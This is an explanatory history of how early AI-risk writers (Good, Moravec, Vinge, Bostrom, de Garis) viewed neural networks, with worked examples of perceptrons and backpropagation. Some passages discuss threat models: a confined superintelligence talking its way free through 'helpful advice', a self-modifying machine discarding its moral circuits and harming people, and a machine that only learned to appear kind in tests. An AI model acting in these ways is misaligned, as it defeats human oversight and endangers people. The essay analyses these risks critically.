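# What early AI-risk thinkers thought of neural networks, and how their views changed

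## Background: neural networks and the first AI-risk writers

A neural network is a program made of connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, are numbers learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Nearly every leading AI system of 2026 is a neural network. Around 2000, when a small group of people began to write seriously about the dangers of machines smarter than humans, neural networks were best known for tasks like reading handwritten digits. Most of the group planned instead for machines whose goals and reasoning people would design and could inspect. Many thought neural networks were unsafe, unpromising or both, while a minority expected brain-inspired learning machines to reach human level.

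Their arguments assume a rough idea of how a network works and what the alternatives were.

### One unit, and a problem it cannot solve

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above a threshold, the unit outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights set to 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or".

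By the late 1950s researchers had a procedure, the perceptron rule, for finding the weights automatically. If the unit turns on for an example when it should stay off, the rule raises the threshold by 1 and lowers the weight of every active input by 1. If the unit stays off when it should turn on, the rule does the opposite. The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* points out that this simple rule always finds weights that work, provided such weights exist.

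For some very easy tasks they don't. The standard case is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, output off: 0 < θ
- only the second input on, output on: w₂ > θ
- only the first input on, output on: w₁ > θ
- both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

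A single unit cannot compute XOR. The threshold would have to be positive, with each of the two weights larger than the threshold but their sum smaller, which is impossible because two numbers that each exceed a positive threshold add up to more than it. Geometrically, a single unit draws one straight line through the space of possible inputs, and XOR puts matching answers at opposite corners of a square, so no single line can separate the two answers.

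Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output is enough to overcome this particular limit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) give an example with hand-chosen weights in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on, and it feeds the output unit through a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and also receives both inputs directly, each with a weight of 1. It therefore receives 1 and turns on when only one input is on, but receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off when both are on.

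Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could do this, but the field lacked a general way to find the weights. A training example gives the right answer for the output unit but not for the hidden one, so the perceptron rule cannot correct the hidden unit. According to *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, Minsky and Papert believed nobody would find a general procedure.

### Backpropagation

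Backpropagation is that procedure. Several groups discovered it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recount in a review of the field, and the work of Rumelhart and colleagues made it widely known. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main figures in what follows, gave his own account of this history in 2008.)

The method first replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then calculates, for every weight, whether raising it would increase or reduce the error, and how fast. This calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, which gives the method its name. Finally, the method adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

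The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row. Let each unit use the common logistic curve, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope at any point is f × (1 − f). Suppose the input is 1 and the right answer is 1. The weight from input to hidden unit starts at 0.5, the weight from hidden unit to output starts at 1, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 0.5. Leaving thresholds out and rounding the figures, one update goes like this:

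| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the hidden unit | f(0.5 × 1) | 0.622 |
| Activity of the output unit | f(1 × 0.622) | 0.651 |
| Error | 1 − 0.651 | 0.349 |
| Error signal at the output | 0.349 × slope of 0.227 | 0.079 |
| Change in the hidden-to-output weight | 0.5 × 0.079 × 0.622 | +0.025 |
| Error signal at the hidden unit | 0.079 × weight of 1 × slope of 0.235 | 0.019 |
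| Change in the input-to-hidden weight | 0.5 × 0.019 × 1 | +0.009 |

The weights are now 1.025 and 0.509. With these weights, the network outputs 0.655, up from 0.651. This is a tiny improvement, and training repeats the step a great many times over many examples.

The row for the hidden unit's error signal shows how the method solves the old problem. No example specifies what that unit should do, so the method assigns it a share of the output's error in proportion to the weight connecting the two. If there are several output units, the method adds up the shares. Rumelhart and colleagues also note that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which matters a good deal in large networks.

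Their own network solved XOR after 558 passes through the four cases. Critics worried that methods of this type, which search only by reducing error at each step, could get stuck in a "local minimum", a set of weights that is still wrong but that no small change improves. This happened twice in hundreds of XOR runs.

Training found roughly the mirror image of the hand-made solution, with a hidden unit that turned on when neither input was on. In another test, Rumelhart and colleagues passed eight patterns through three hidden units and expected a binary code, since three on-off units have exactly eight combinations. Training produced a code that also used half-on values. These networks are small enough that a patient person can still work out what they do (the XOR network has five weights and two thresholds). But already in 1985, the researchers chose the task and the wiring, and training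 determined how the network solved the task.

### Written rules and evolved designs

In symbolic AI, also known as "good old-fashioned AI", a person writes out how to solve the task. The program manipulates explicit symbols by explicit rules, such as "IF the engine does not turn over AND the lights are dim, THEN suspect the battery." *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) describes how programmers extend such systems by adding a rule when no existing one fits the situation. A typical successful commercial system needed only a few hundred rules, and a person could read all of them.

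A program built from readable rules can still be unpredictable. Minsky warned that as rules pile up, each new one is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways, and that symbolic systems coped badly with exceptions and everyday common sense. But people could still inspect the rules, which is a large attraction for someone who wants to check a machine's goals before turning it on.

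The rival camp, connectionism, held that intelligence can be explained and built with networks of simple, neuron-like units. Minsky wanted to combine the two approaches. He thought the most serious limitation of networks was what he called the "Problem of Opacity", meaning that a network stores its knowledge in numerical coefficients and nothing outside the network can access that knowledge. He thought this would hurt performance. If knowledge doesn't come in separate pieces, he argued, it is hard to work out which part of it deserves credit for a success, or to form a new hypothesis by altering an old one. He therefore expected large uniform networks to start failing on bigger problems, though he allowed that the failures might come only at scales too large to matter in practice.

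The early risk writers often mentioned evolutionary algorithms alongside neural networks. An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate designs at random, keeps those that score best, and repeats. Applied to the little network above, it might make a hundred copies with slightly different weights, run them all, keep the ten whose output comes closest to 1, and then copy those ten with new random changes. Because it never calculates which way a weight should move, it is less efficient than backpropagation where both can be used, but it also works where there is no slope to follow, such as in choosing how many units to have and how to connect them. Researchers could combine the methods, and some evolved neural networks outright. Either way, the final design is kept because it scored well, and nobody has written down how it works.

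### Out of fashion, 2000 to 2008

Neural networks in this period were useful, small and unpopular. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day. In 2003 three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reported a 0.4% error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, the best result they knew of. Their network had roughly 130,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they published. They opened the same paper by observing that neural networks had fallen out of favour. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was associated with a lower chance of acceptance.

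Researchers had reasons for neglecting neural networks. LeCun and colleagues, in their 2015 review, recall a common belief that training would get trapped in poor local minima, which had rarely happened in the XOR runs. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought good results took "arcane black magic". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that most computer vision researchers believed vision systems had to be carefully designed by hand. A small group revived interest in networks with many layers around 2006, but word spread slowly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton AI course in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. So an AI-risk writer who dismissed them in 2003 or 2008 agreed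 with many respected researchers.

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a version of a 60-million-weight network in a contest to name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Backpropagation was already decades old, and they concluded that deep networks had mostly needed far more labelled data and computing power.

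### The writers and where they met

The first AI-risk writers were few, and many of them knew one another from the internet. Their oldest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, which dates from the early 1990s. It was a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and they discussed superintelligent machines alongside life extension and nanotechnology. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson posted there, as did Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and still a teenager when he joined.

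Yudkowsky later started his own mailing list, SL4, for people who wanted to discuss superintelligence seriously. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, argued with Yudkowsky there. So did Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

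Two organisations employed some of these people. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build a superhuman AI. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it gave the subject an academic base until it closed in 2024.

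From late 2006, much of the public argument moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning and its failures written mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky. LessWrong, a community site that started with Yudkowsky's essays from that blog, followed in 2009.

None of these places was a machine-learning department, and few of the regulars trained neural networks for a living. Much of the writing they left is emails and blog posts, written quickly in the middle of arguments. The same person may dismiss neural networks one year and partly retract the dismissal a few years later, so the date and exact wording of a remark matter more than they would in journal articles.

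### Three questions

A remark such as "neural networks are a bad way to build AI" can mean several things. It may be about whether training a network could ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work. It may be about timing, since a person can accept that networks would eventually produce AGI and still expect another method to do so first. Or it may be about safety, meaning whether anybody could make such a system reliably do what people want.

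Whether neural networks would work and whether they would be safe are surprisingly independent questions. Minsky took the opacity of big networks as a reason to expect that they would stop improving. Someone who expects them to keep improving can take the same opacity as a reason to fear them, and will find each new success more worrying. A win like the one in 2012 is evidence about whether and how soon networks will work, but it is almost no evidence about whether a much more capable network would be safe. A writer could therefore be badly wrong about what neural networks would achieve and still be right about the danger.

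## Brain-like machines as the expected route, 1965 to 1998

Writers on AI risk came to distrust neural networks fairly late. The paper that made the phrase "intelligence explosion" famous is mostly about artificial neurons. For the next three decades, the best-known forecasters of superhuman machines treated the brain as a model to copy, or at least used it to estimate how much computing power such machines would need.

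### An intelligence explosion in a neural network

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

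Good's argument works for any kind of machine, but he thought the first ultraintelligent one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", mainly because the brain does so much at once. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Although he expected computers to switch perhaps a million times faster than neurons, he thought they would have to work in parallel to compete with the brain. He allowed that a machine made of reliable parts might not need to. He suggested building the connections from tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the weight of each connection set by how accurately they were tuned.

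Good drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how the network would work. Hebb had proposed that a single idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for a moment, which Good put at about half a second. Good added smaller, more tightly connected groups called subassemblies, which typically stay active for some ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and help determine which assembly comes next. On this theory, two ideas are associated when their assemblies share subassemblies. Someone who has often met "bus" with "fare" can connect "ferry" with "fare" without having heard the two together, because "bus" and "ferry" appear alongside similar words. Good supposed that a new assembly tends to form for a cluster of such words, and that this is how a brain arrives at an abstraction like "vehicle".

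In Good's scheme, learning changes the strengths of the connections. Each connection has a limited number of possible strengths. When it helps make a neuron fire, it has a small chance of moving up one step, and when it goes unused for a while, it has a small chance of moving down. Without the downward steps, too many connections would end up at full strength and the memories would blur together. A teacher would reward and punish the machine, which would pick up the meanings of words "in much the same manner as a child learns", so the designers would not have to solve the problems of meaning themselves.

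This is a long way from a working design. The rule has nothing like backpropagation's method of calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. Good knew that forming abstractions was the weak point, and called it one of the "most vital problems" in building such a machine. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he reported that Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it, and that nobody had properly reported the experiments. He still guessed that if people built a really useful artificial brain in the next century at all, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000.

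### How much computing a brain does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated a date more carefully. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he took a piece of the nervous system that engineers already knew how to imitate, measured the computing power the imitation needed, and scaled up to the whole brain.

The piece he chose was the retina, which detects edges and movement before anything reaches the brain proper. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the sum. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each comparable detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

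1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

He expected that much power in cheap machines in the 2020s.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the doubtful step. *Mind Children* gave a total of only 10 trillion. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 article puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by number of neurons would multiply by just 1,000 and lower the answer to 1 trillion.

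Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power when playing chess. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the match as support for his estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check is close to circular.

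A hundredfold error, however, moves the date by only seven to ten years if computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months. Disagreement about the brain therefore has a limited effect on forecasts of this type, including one that Shane Legg made later. Funding caused more of the slippage in Moravec's dates. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach what he then estimated was needed, 1 trillion operations per second, in about ten years. No such programme came, and his later forecast relied instead on a $1,000 computer reaching 100 trillion by about 2030.

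He also used his hardware argument to explain why AI had disappointed for so long. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at around a million instructions per second, roughly equivalent to an insect on his scale. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

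Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend in a talk for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
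- biological improvement of the human mind

All but the last depend largely on better hardware. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge accepted that if this was true, the event might never happen.

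In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's connections. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, carrying 100 signals a second at 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

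The lower forecast came true on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. But he also pointed out that the lower bound allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, too few to simulate neurons one by one. It assumes that somebody can write efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons, as engineers could for the retina. He thought people might learn to do that for the rest of the brain only after they had built a human-level AI.

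### Where the software would come from

The authors differed much more over software than over hardware, and Moravec did not champion neural networks. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s, and said that each had produced some simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He thought directly imitating nervous systems was slow because examining a working brain is tedious. He preferred to build robots that could see and move, and to add abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them.

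He nevertheless expected these robots to learn. In the version he planned for 2010 to 2020, each step of a program would have several alternatives, each with a weight. If a robot kept banging its elbow while chopping beef with its right hand, a "pain" program would lower the weight of that option until the robot switched to its left. A "pleasure" program would raise weights when a job went well. By 1998 he was arguing that programmers could write every detail of a robot program of a few hundred thousand bytes, but that programs of tens of millions of bytes learned most of their content from examples.

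Moravec thought the brain followed the same pattern. An insect has about 100,000 neurons, and its genome is big enough to specify how each one connects. The human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to do this for 100 billion neurons, so experience must shape most of the connections. Unlike a brain, a trained program can be copied, so a factory could train one robot on an enormous computer and ship the results to all the others.

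Bostrom made the fullest case for copying the brain's way of learning. He dismissed Cyc, a project whose staff had spent over a decade typing in facts and rules, as unlikely to convince any sceptic that superintelligence was near. He also saw problems with backpropagation. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, he wrote, but training time tended to increase dramatically with size. It also needed somebody to supply the right answer for every output, and such answers are rarely available in the real world. He was more hopeful about Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and doesn't need to be given the right answers. He thought it would have to be combined with rewards and perhaps other mechanisms, but that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules in all.

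A designer would also need the brain's starting structure. Bostrom pointed to evidence that evolution had not built a separate, intricate mechanism for every mental skill, which would have made copying that structure hopeless. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex looks like a general-purpose learner whose specialities depend heavily on its input. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the basic principles in about fifteen years, or by about 2012.

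### The argument from the brain's existence

The strong version of the shared argument starts from the fact that human brains are physical objects that produce human-level intelligence, so it is possible for a physical object to do so. Brains do it with networks that learn by changing their connections, so a powerful enough computer running the brain's learning rules should get there too. Good and Bostrom come closest to making this argument, and Bostrom's later essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* sums up the practical advice as "copy nature's solution".

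The brain's existence is good evidence that the problem has a solution, but little evidence of how hard the solution is to find. The genome argument has a similar limit. The genome's few billion bits cannot list every connection in a brain, but they amount to hundreds of megabytes, enough for a very complicated design. Bostrom considered the awkward case of whales and dolphins, some of which have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He replied that the crucial difference could be quite simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, a team could copy nearly everything about the brain, miss that one simple thing, and build a system without abstract language.

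Designers also need hardware faster than the brain. A machine that runs only at the brain's speed takes as long as a childhood to show whether its design works, and designers need many attempts. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he concluded that success would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Moravec's factory computers, which might have a thousand times the power of the machine inside a robot, would help with the same problem.

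Each author leaves a different part of the argument unsupported. Good sketches how rewards and cell assemblies might produce abstract thought but gives no evidence that they would. Moravec argues carefully for the computing power, then assumes that robotics will supply programs to use it. Vinge hardly discusses how the software would work. He imagines that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible, who were "just tweaking some parameters". Bostrom labelled his fifteen years of neuroscience a guess. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

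Bostrom guessed 2012, which happens to be the year Krizhevsky and colleagues won the image-recognition contest. They used backpropagation in a network far larger than Bostrom thought the method could handle, and they didn't need to discover the brain's own learning rules first. His worry about scaling was common in 1998, and he was still broadly right that AI would advance through learning networks and more computing power.

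### Who would be in control

A person who accepted all of this would still not know how to make the machine do what people want. Good had noticed the problem by 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he didn't say how. In 1965 he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This assumes most of what needs explaining, since a machine that honestly tells people how to control it is already doing what they want. He opened the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

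Moravec saw the replacement of people as good news. *Mind Children* describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, The New Atlantis). He thought of the machines as humanity's children, who would spread through the universe while people stayed on Earth in a sort of nature reserve. People who wanted to join them could have a robot surgeon transfer their minds to a computer, layer by layer. In the meantime, laws programmed into robot-run companies would keep them obedient. Charles Platt, interviewing him for *Wired* in *Superhumanism* (1995), said that a system seemed unstable if it needed a second set of rules for robots that broke the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that crafting those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Hugo de Garis, who was building neural machines in the same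 decade, was much more pessimistic about where they would lead.

Vinge gave the most thought to why control might fail. He argued that confining the machine wouldn't work, even if it could communicate only through a narrow channel. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, a year of its thinking would take about half a minute of theirs, and it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He had hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer, but gave up that hope because humans carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition, and he thought a mind built from scratch might even be kinder.

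Bostrom wrote only a few sentences in 1998 about how to control a superintelligence, though his 2014 book would be largely about that problem. He wrote that it was a "contentious topic" whether programmers could arrange a superintelligence's motivations to guarantee that it never harmed people. He expected people to build one with or without such a guarantee.

None of these objections is specific to neural networks. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would be just as dangerous if programmers had written every line of its code. Only Good, in the 1959 lecture, treated the choice between brain-like machines and ordinary programs as a matter of safety, and his reason was timing rather than opacity. He suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to the critical size for an explosion, so people would have very little time between having no good machines and having a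 great many. He thought work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen that period and give people a chance to adapt.

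## Warnings from builders of evolved neural machines, 1989 to 2002

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. His objection to such machines was specific to how people would make them. He thought a brain was too complicated to design, so engineers would have to evolve one, and nobody would understand the result well enough to know how it would treat people. He still wanted to build one. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, gave a similar warning based on much simpler robots.

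### Evolving a small network

De Garis (2001) recalls in *The Artilect War* that he began evolving neural networks in about 1989, as a doctoral student in Brussels. He used a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm in which a string of symbols, the "chromosome", describes each candidate. His networks had at most 16 neurons, each connected to all the others and to itself, so a 16-neuron network had 256 weights. He wrote each weight as eight bits, so a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network. Starting from random strings, he used each network to move a pair of stick legs on a screen, copied the strings whose legs went furthest, and randomly changed the copies, repeating the process until the legs walked.

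He then evolved separate networks that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn and peck at food, and others that detected signals and chose between behaviours. He thought thousands of these "modules" together would make an artificial brain. But every new module slowed the simulation, and his computer could run only about a dozen.

In 1993 de Garis started the CAM-Brain project at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, to do the same thing in special hardware. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state at each time step by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and its neighbours'. De Garis wrote rules that made cells grow into neurons and fibres. The two-dimensional version took about 11,000 rules. The three-dimensional version took far too many to build into chips, roughly 60,000 according to his book but over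 160,000 according to an earlier paper, *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996).

In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, came up with a much simpler scheme, and the engineer Michael Korkin built a machine to run it. De Garis and Korkin (2001) explain in *An artificial brain* how it works:

1. A module starts as a cube of blank cells, 24 on each side. The chromosome determines where the neurons go, and gives every cell six bits, one for each face.
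2. Each neuron starts a fibre at each of its six faces. If the bit for that face is 1, the fibre is an axon, which carries signals away from the neuron. If the bit is 0, it is a dendrite, which carries signals towards the neuron.
3. At each tick, a fibre spreads into a neighbouring blank cell if the bit on the face between them is 1. After several hundred ticks the cube is full.
4. The machine feeds in signals. A signal crosses from an axon to a dendrite where the two touch, and when it reaches a neuron it adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1, depending on another bit in the chromosome. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.
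5. The machine scores the module by comparing its output with the output the designer wanted.
6. The best of about 100 modules become parents. The machine copies and mutates their chromosomes to make the next generation, and repeats the process for several hundred generations.
7. The machine stores the winner in memory. People decide what each module should do and draw the plan for connecting up to 64,000 of them.

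Steps 1 to 6 were supposed to take about a second. Each connection could only have a weight of +1 or −1, so evolution mostly determined the wiring. One module's chromosome had 91,008 bits: six for each of the 13,824 cells, plus seven for each of the 1,152 possible neuron positions (one to place the neuron and six for the signs of its connections).

The team tried the scheme in software before the machine was ready. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) report in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* that they evolved a module for XOR, which a single unit can't compute, in about 20 generations of 15 candidates. They ran each of the four input pairs for 64 ticks and gave a point for every tick with the right output. The best module scored 240 out of 256, and it lost 15 of those 16 points while the first signals were still passing through it.

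They attached more importance to a module for detecting a moving line. Its score depended on how much more it fired when a horizontal line moved repeatedly down a 12-by-12 grid of inputs than when 12 inputs fired at random at each tick. The winner fired 35 more times for the line, and the team had "no idea" how it did so. They accepted this as a drawback of evolution, which they thought gave better engineering but worse science. They expected hardly anybody would care how one module among millions worked.

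But the test was narrow, and a module that responded to any regular pattern could have scored as well as one that detected movement. The team didn't know how the circuit worked, so they relied only on its score when they called it a line-motion detector.

### A billion neurons by 2001

When the project started, de Garis announced that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers were then working with tens or hundreds, and he recalls that people laughed at him. In the 1996 paper he estimated that ten machines with the electronics of 2001 could evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion in about 19 months.

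This estimate has a large gap because it counts the extra time needed to run a bigger network but assumes that finding a good one would take no more attempts. De Garis started from a four-neuron network, allowed 10 candidates and 100 generations, and scaled up the time in proportion to the number of neurons. He did call his figures lower bounds, and mentioned that they left out human thinking time and the work of evolving a brain in stages.

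In a 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he still expected to reach the target on time. By 1999, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, a billion neurons had become the "original aim". The figures changed as follows:

| Source | Neurons | Modules | Cell updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis, 1996 | 1 billion by 2001 | thousands | 200 million on an existing machine |
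| De Garis, 1997 | 1 billion by 2001 | 10,000 for a first robot, with about 100 neurons each | over 120 billion |
| De Garis and colleagues, written in December 1998 | up to 37.7 million | 32,768, with up to 1,152 neurons each | 114 to 152 billion |
| De Garis and Korkin, 2001 | 75 million | 64,000, with about 1,000 neurons each | 130 billion |

The hardware was fast for its time, and the record-keepers at Guinness listed it as an artificial brain. But the machine would have 75 million neurons only if somebody evolved and connected all 64,000 modules, and in early 2001 de Garis's team was still evolving them one at a time. He wrote that some modules didn't evolve as he wanted, that others didn't evolve at all, and that he had no theory of how to improve them. He admitted he had no artificial brain to show people, though he thought 75 million neurons instead of a billion was "not bad".

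The first brain was supposed to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. De Garis told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would consider the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. He expected to reach that goal within a couple of years. Two years later, he and Korkin still expected it to take about two more years. In *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a visitor to Korkin's company describes seeing a laptop simulation of the kitten walking.

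The project ended over an unpaid bill, according to de Garis's account, which Broderick (2002) posted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. De Garis had moved in 2000 to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. Starlab didn't pay the full price, so his hardware partner switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis and Korkin had dated the machine's first research use to December 1999, and the book dates the first real evolution experiments to mid-2000, after long delays with untested chips. By his later account, de Garis saw the machine running for only about a month.

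He tried again in China. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he announced a four-year project to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules. According to Wikipedia's article *Hugo de Garis*, he retired in late 2010, before the four years were up.

### Why a built-in moral code might not last

De Garis published his warning years before he had any of this hardware. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called for a world conference on the "artilect", his word for an artificial intellect far beyond the human level.

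De Garis made the argument in detail in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to improve itself, and that it could do so very quickly because its signals travel about a million times faster than those in a brain. He expected it to work by "Darwinian experiments", changing parts of itself and keeping the changes that worked. He thought people could not check these changes in advance, because understanding them would take more intelligence than people have.

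De Garis argued that any mind has some top-level structures that no higher structure judges. If the machine experiments on those, it has no standard left for judging whether the results are good. In biology the only such standard is survival, and he thought the same might be true of artilects. A moral code is another part of the machine, so the experiments could change the "moral circuits" too. The machine might then stop feeling any sympathy for people and, in a shortage of materials, decide to get rid of a hungry inferior species.

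De Garis concluded that rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional "Three Laws of Robotics", which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey, would not work for such a machine, because it could start out with them and later lose them. He accepted that people would build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he didn't count those as artilects, which makes his argument partly true by definition. He thought military competition would lead people to build the uncontrollable kind even when a safer kind was available, because each side would fear that the other was building smarter robot soldiers.

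The weakest part of de Garis's argument is the claim that a machine would have nothing to judge by. A machine can judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. If it cares about people, it will see a change that would make it stop caring as a very bad one. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would usually try to protect their goals for this reason. But protecting goals is good only if the goals were right in the first place, and it requires the machine to predict what a change will do. If the machine understood its own circuits as little as the line-motion detector's makers understood that device, it might have to try changes to find out what they did, and de Garis's worry would apply again.

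De Garis also underestimated how early the trouble could start. In his account, people might succeed in giving a machine good values, which it would later lose by modifying itself. But the line-motion test shows how a machine could have the wrong values from the beginning. Evolution selects for a high score, which machines can reach with very different internal workings. A machine that had only learned to look kind during its tests would pass them. De Garis had what he needed to make this argument in the 1990s. He wrote that his products tended to be "black boxes" and that their internal complexity didn't matter as long as the score kept rising, but he presented this as an advantage of evolution. Yudkowsky objected to evolutionary programming on related grounds in the 2000s.

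By 2008 de Garis had linked the danger of artilects more explicitly to how they would be made. One argument he listed against building them was that engineers would probably evolve them, so their behaviour would be too complex to predict. Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, and de Garis usually claimed only that nobody could rule disaster out.

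### Cosmists and Terrans

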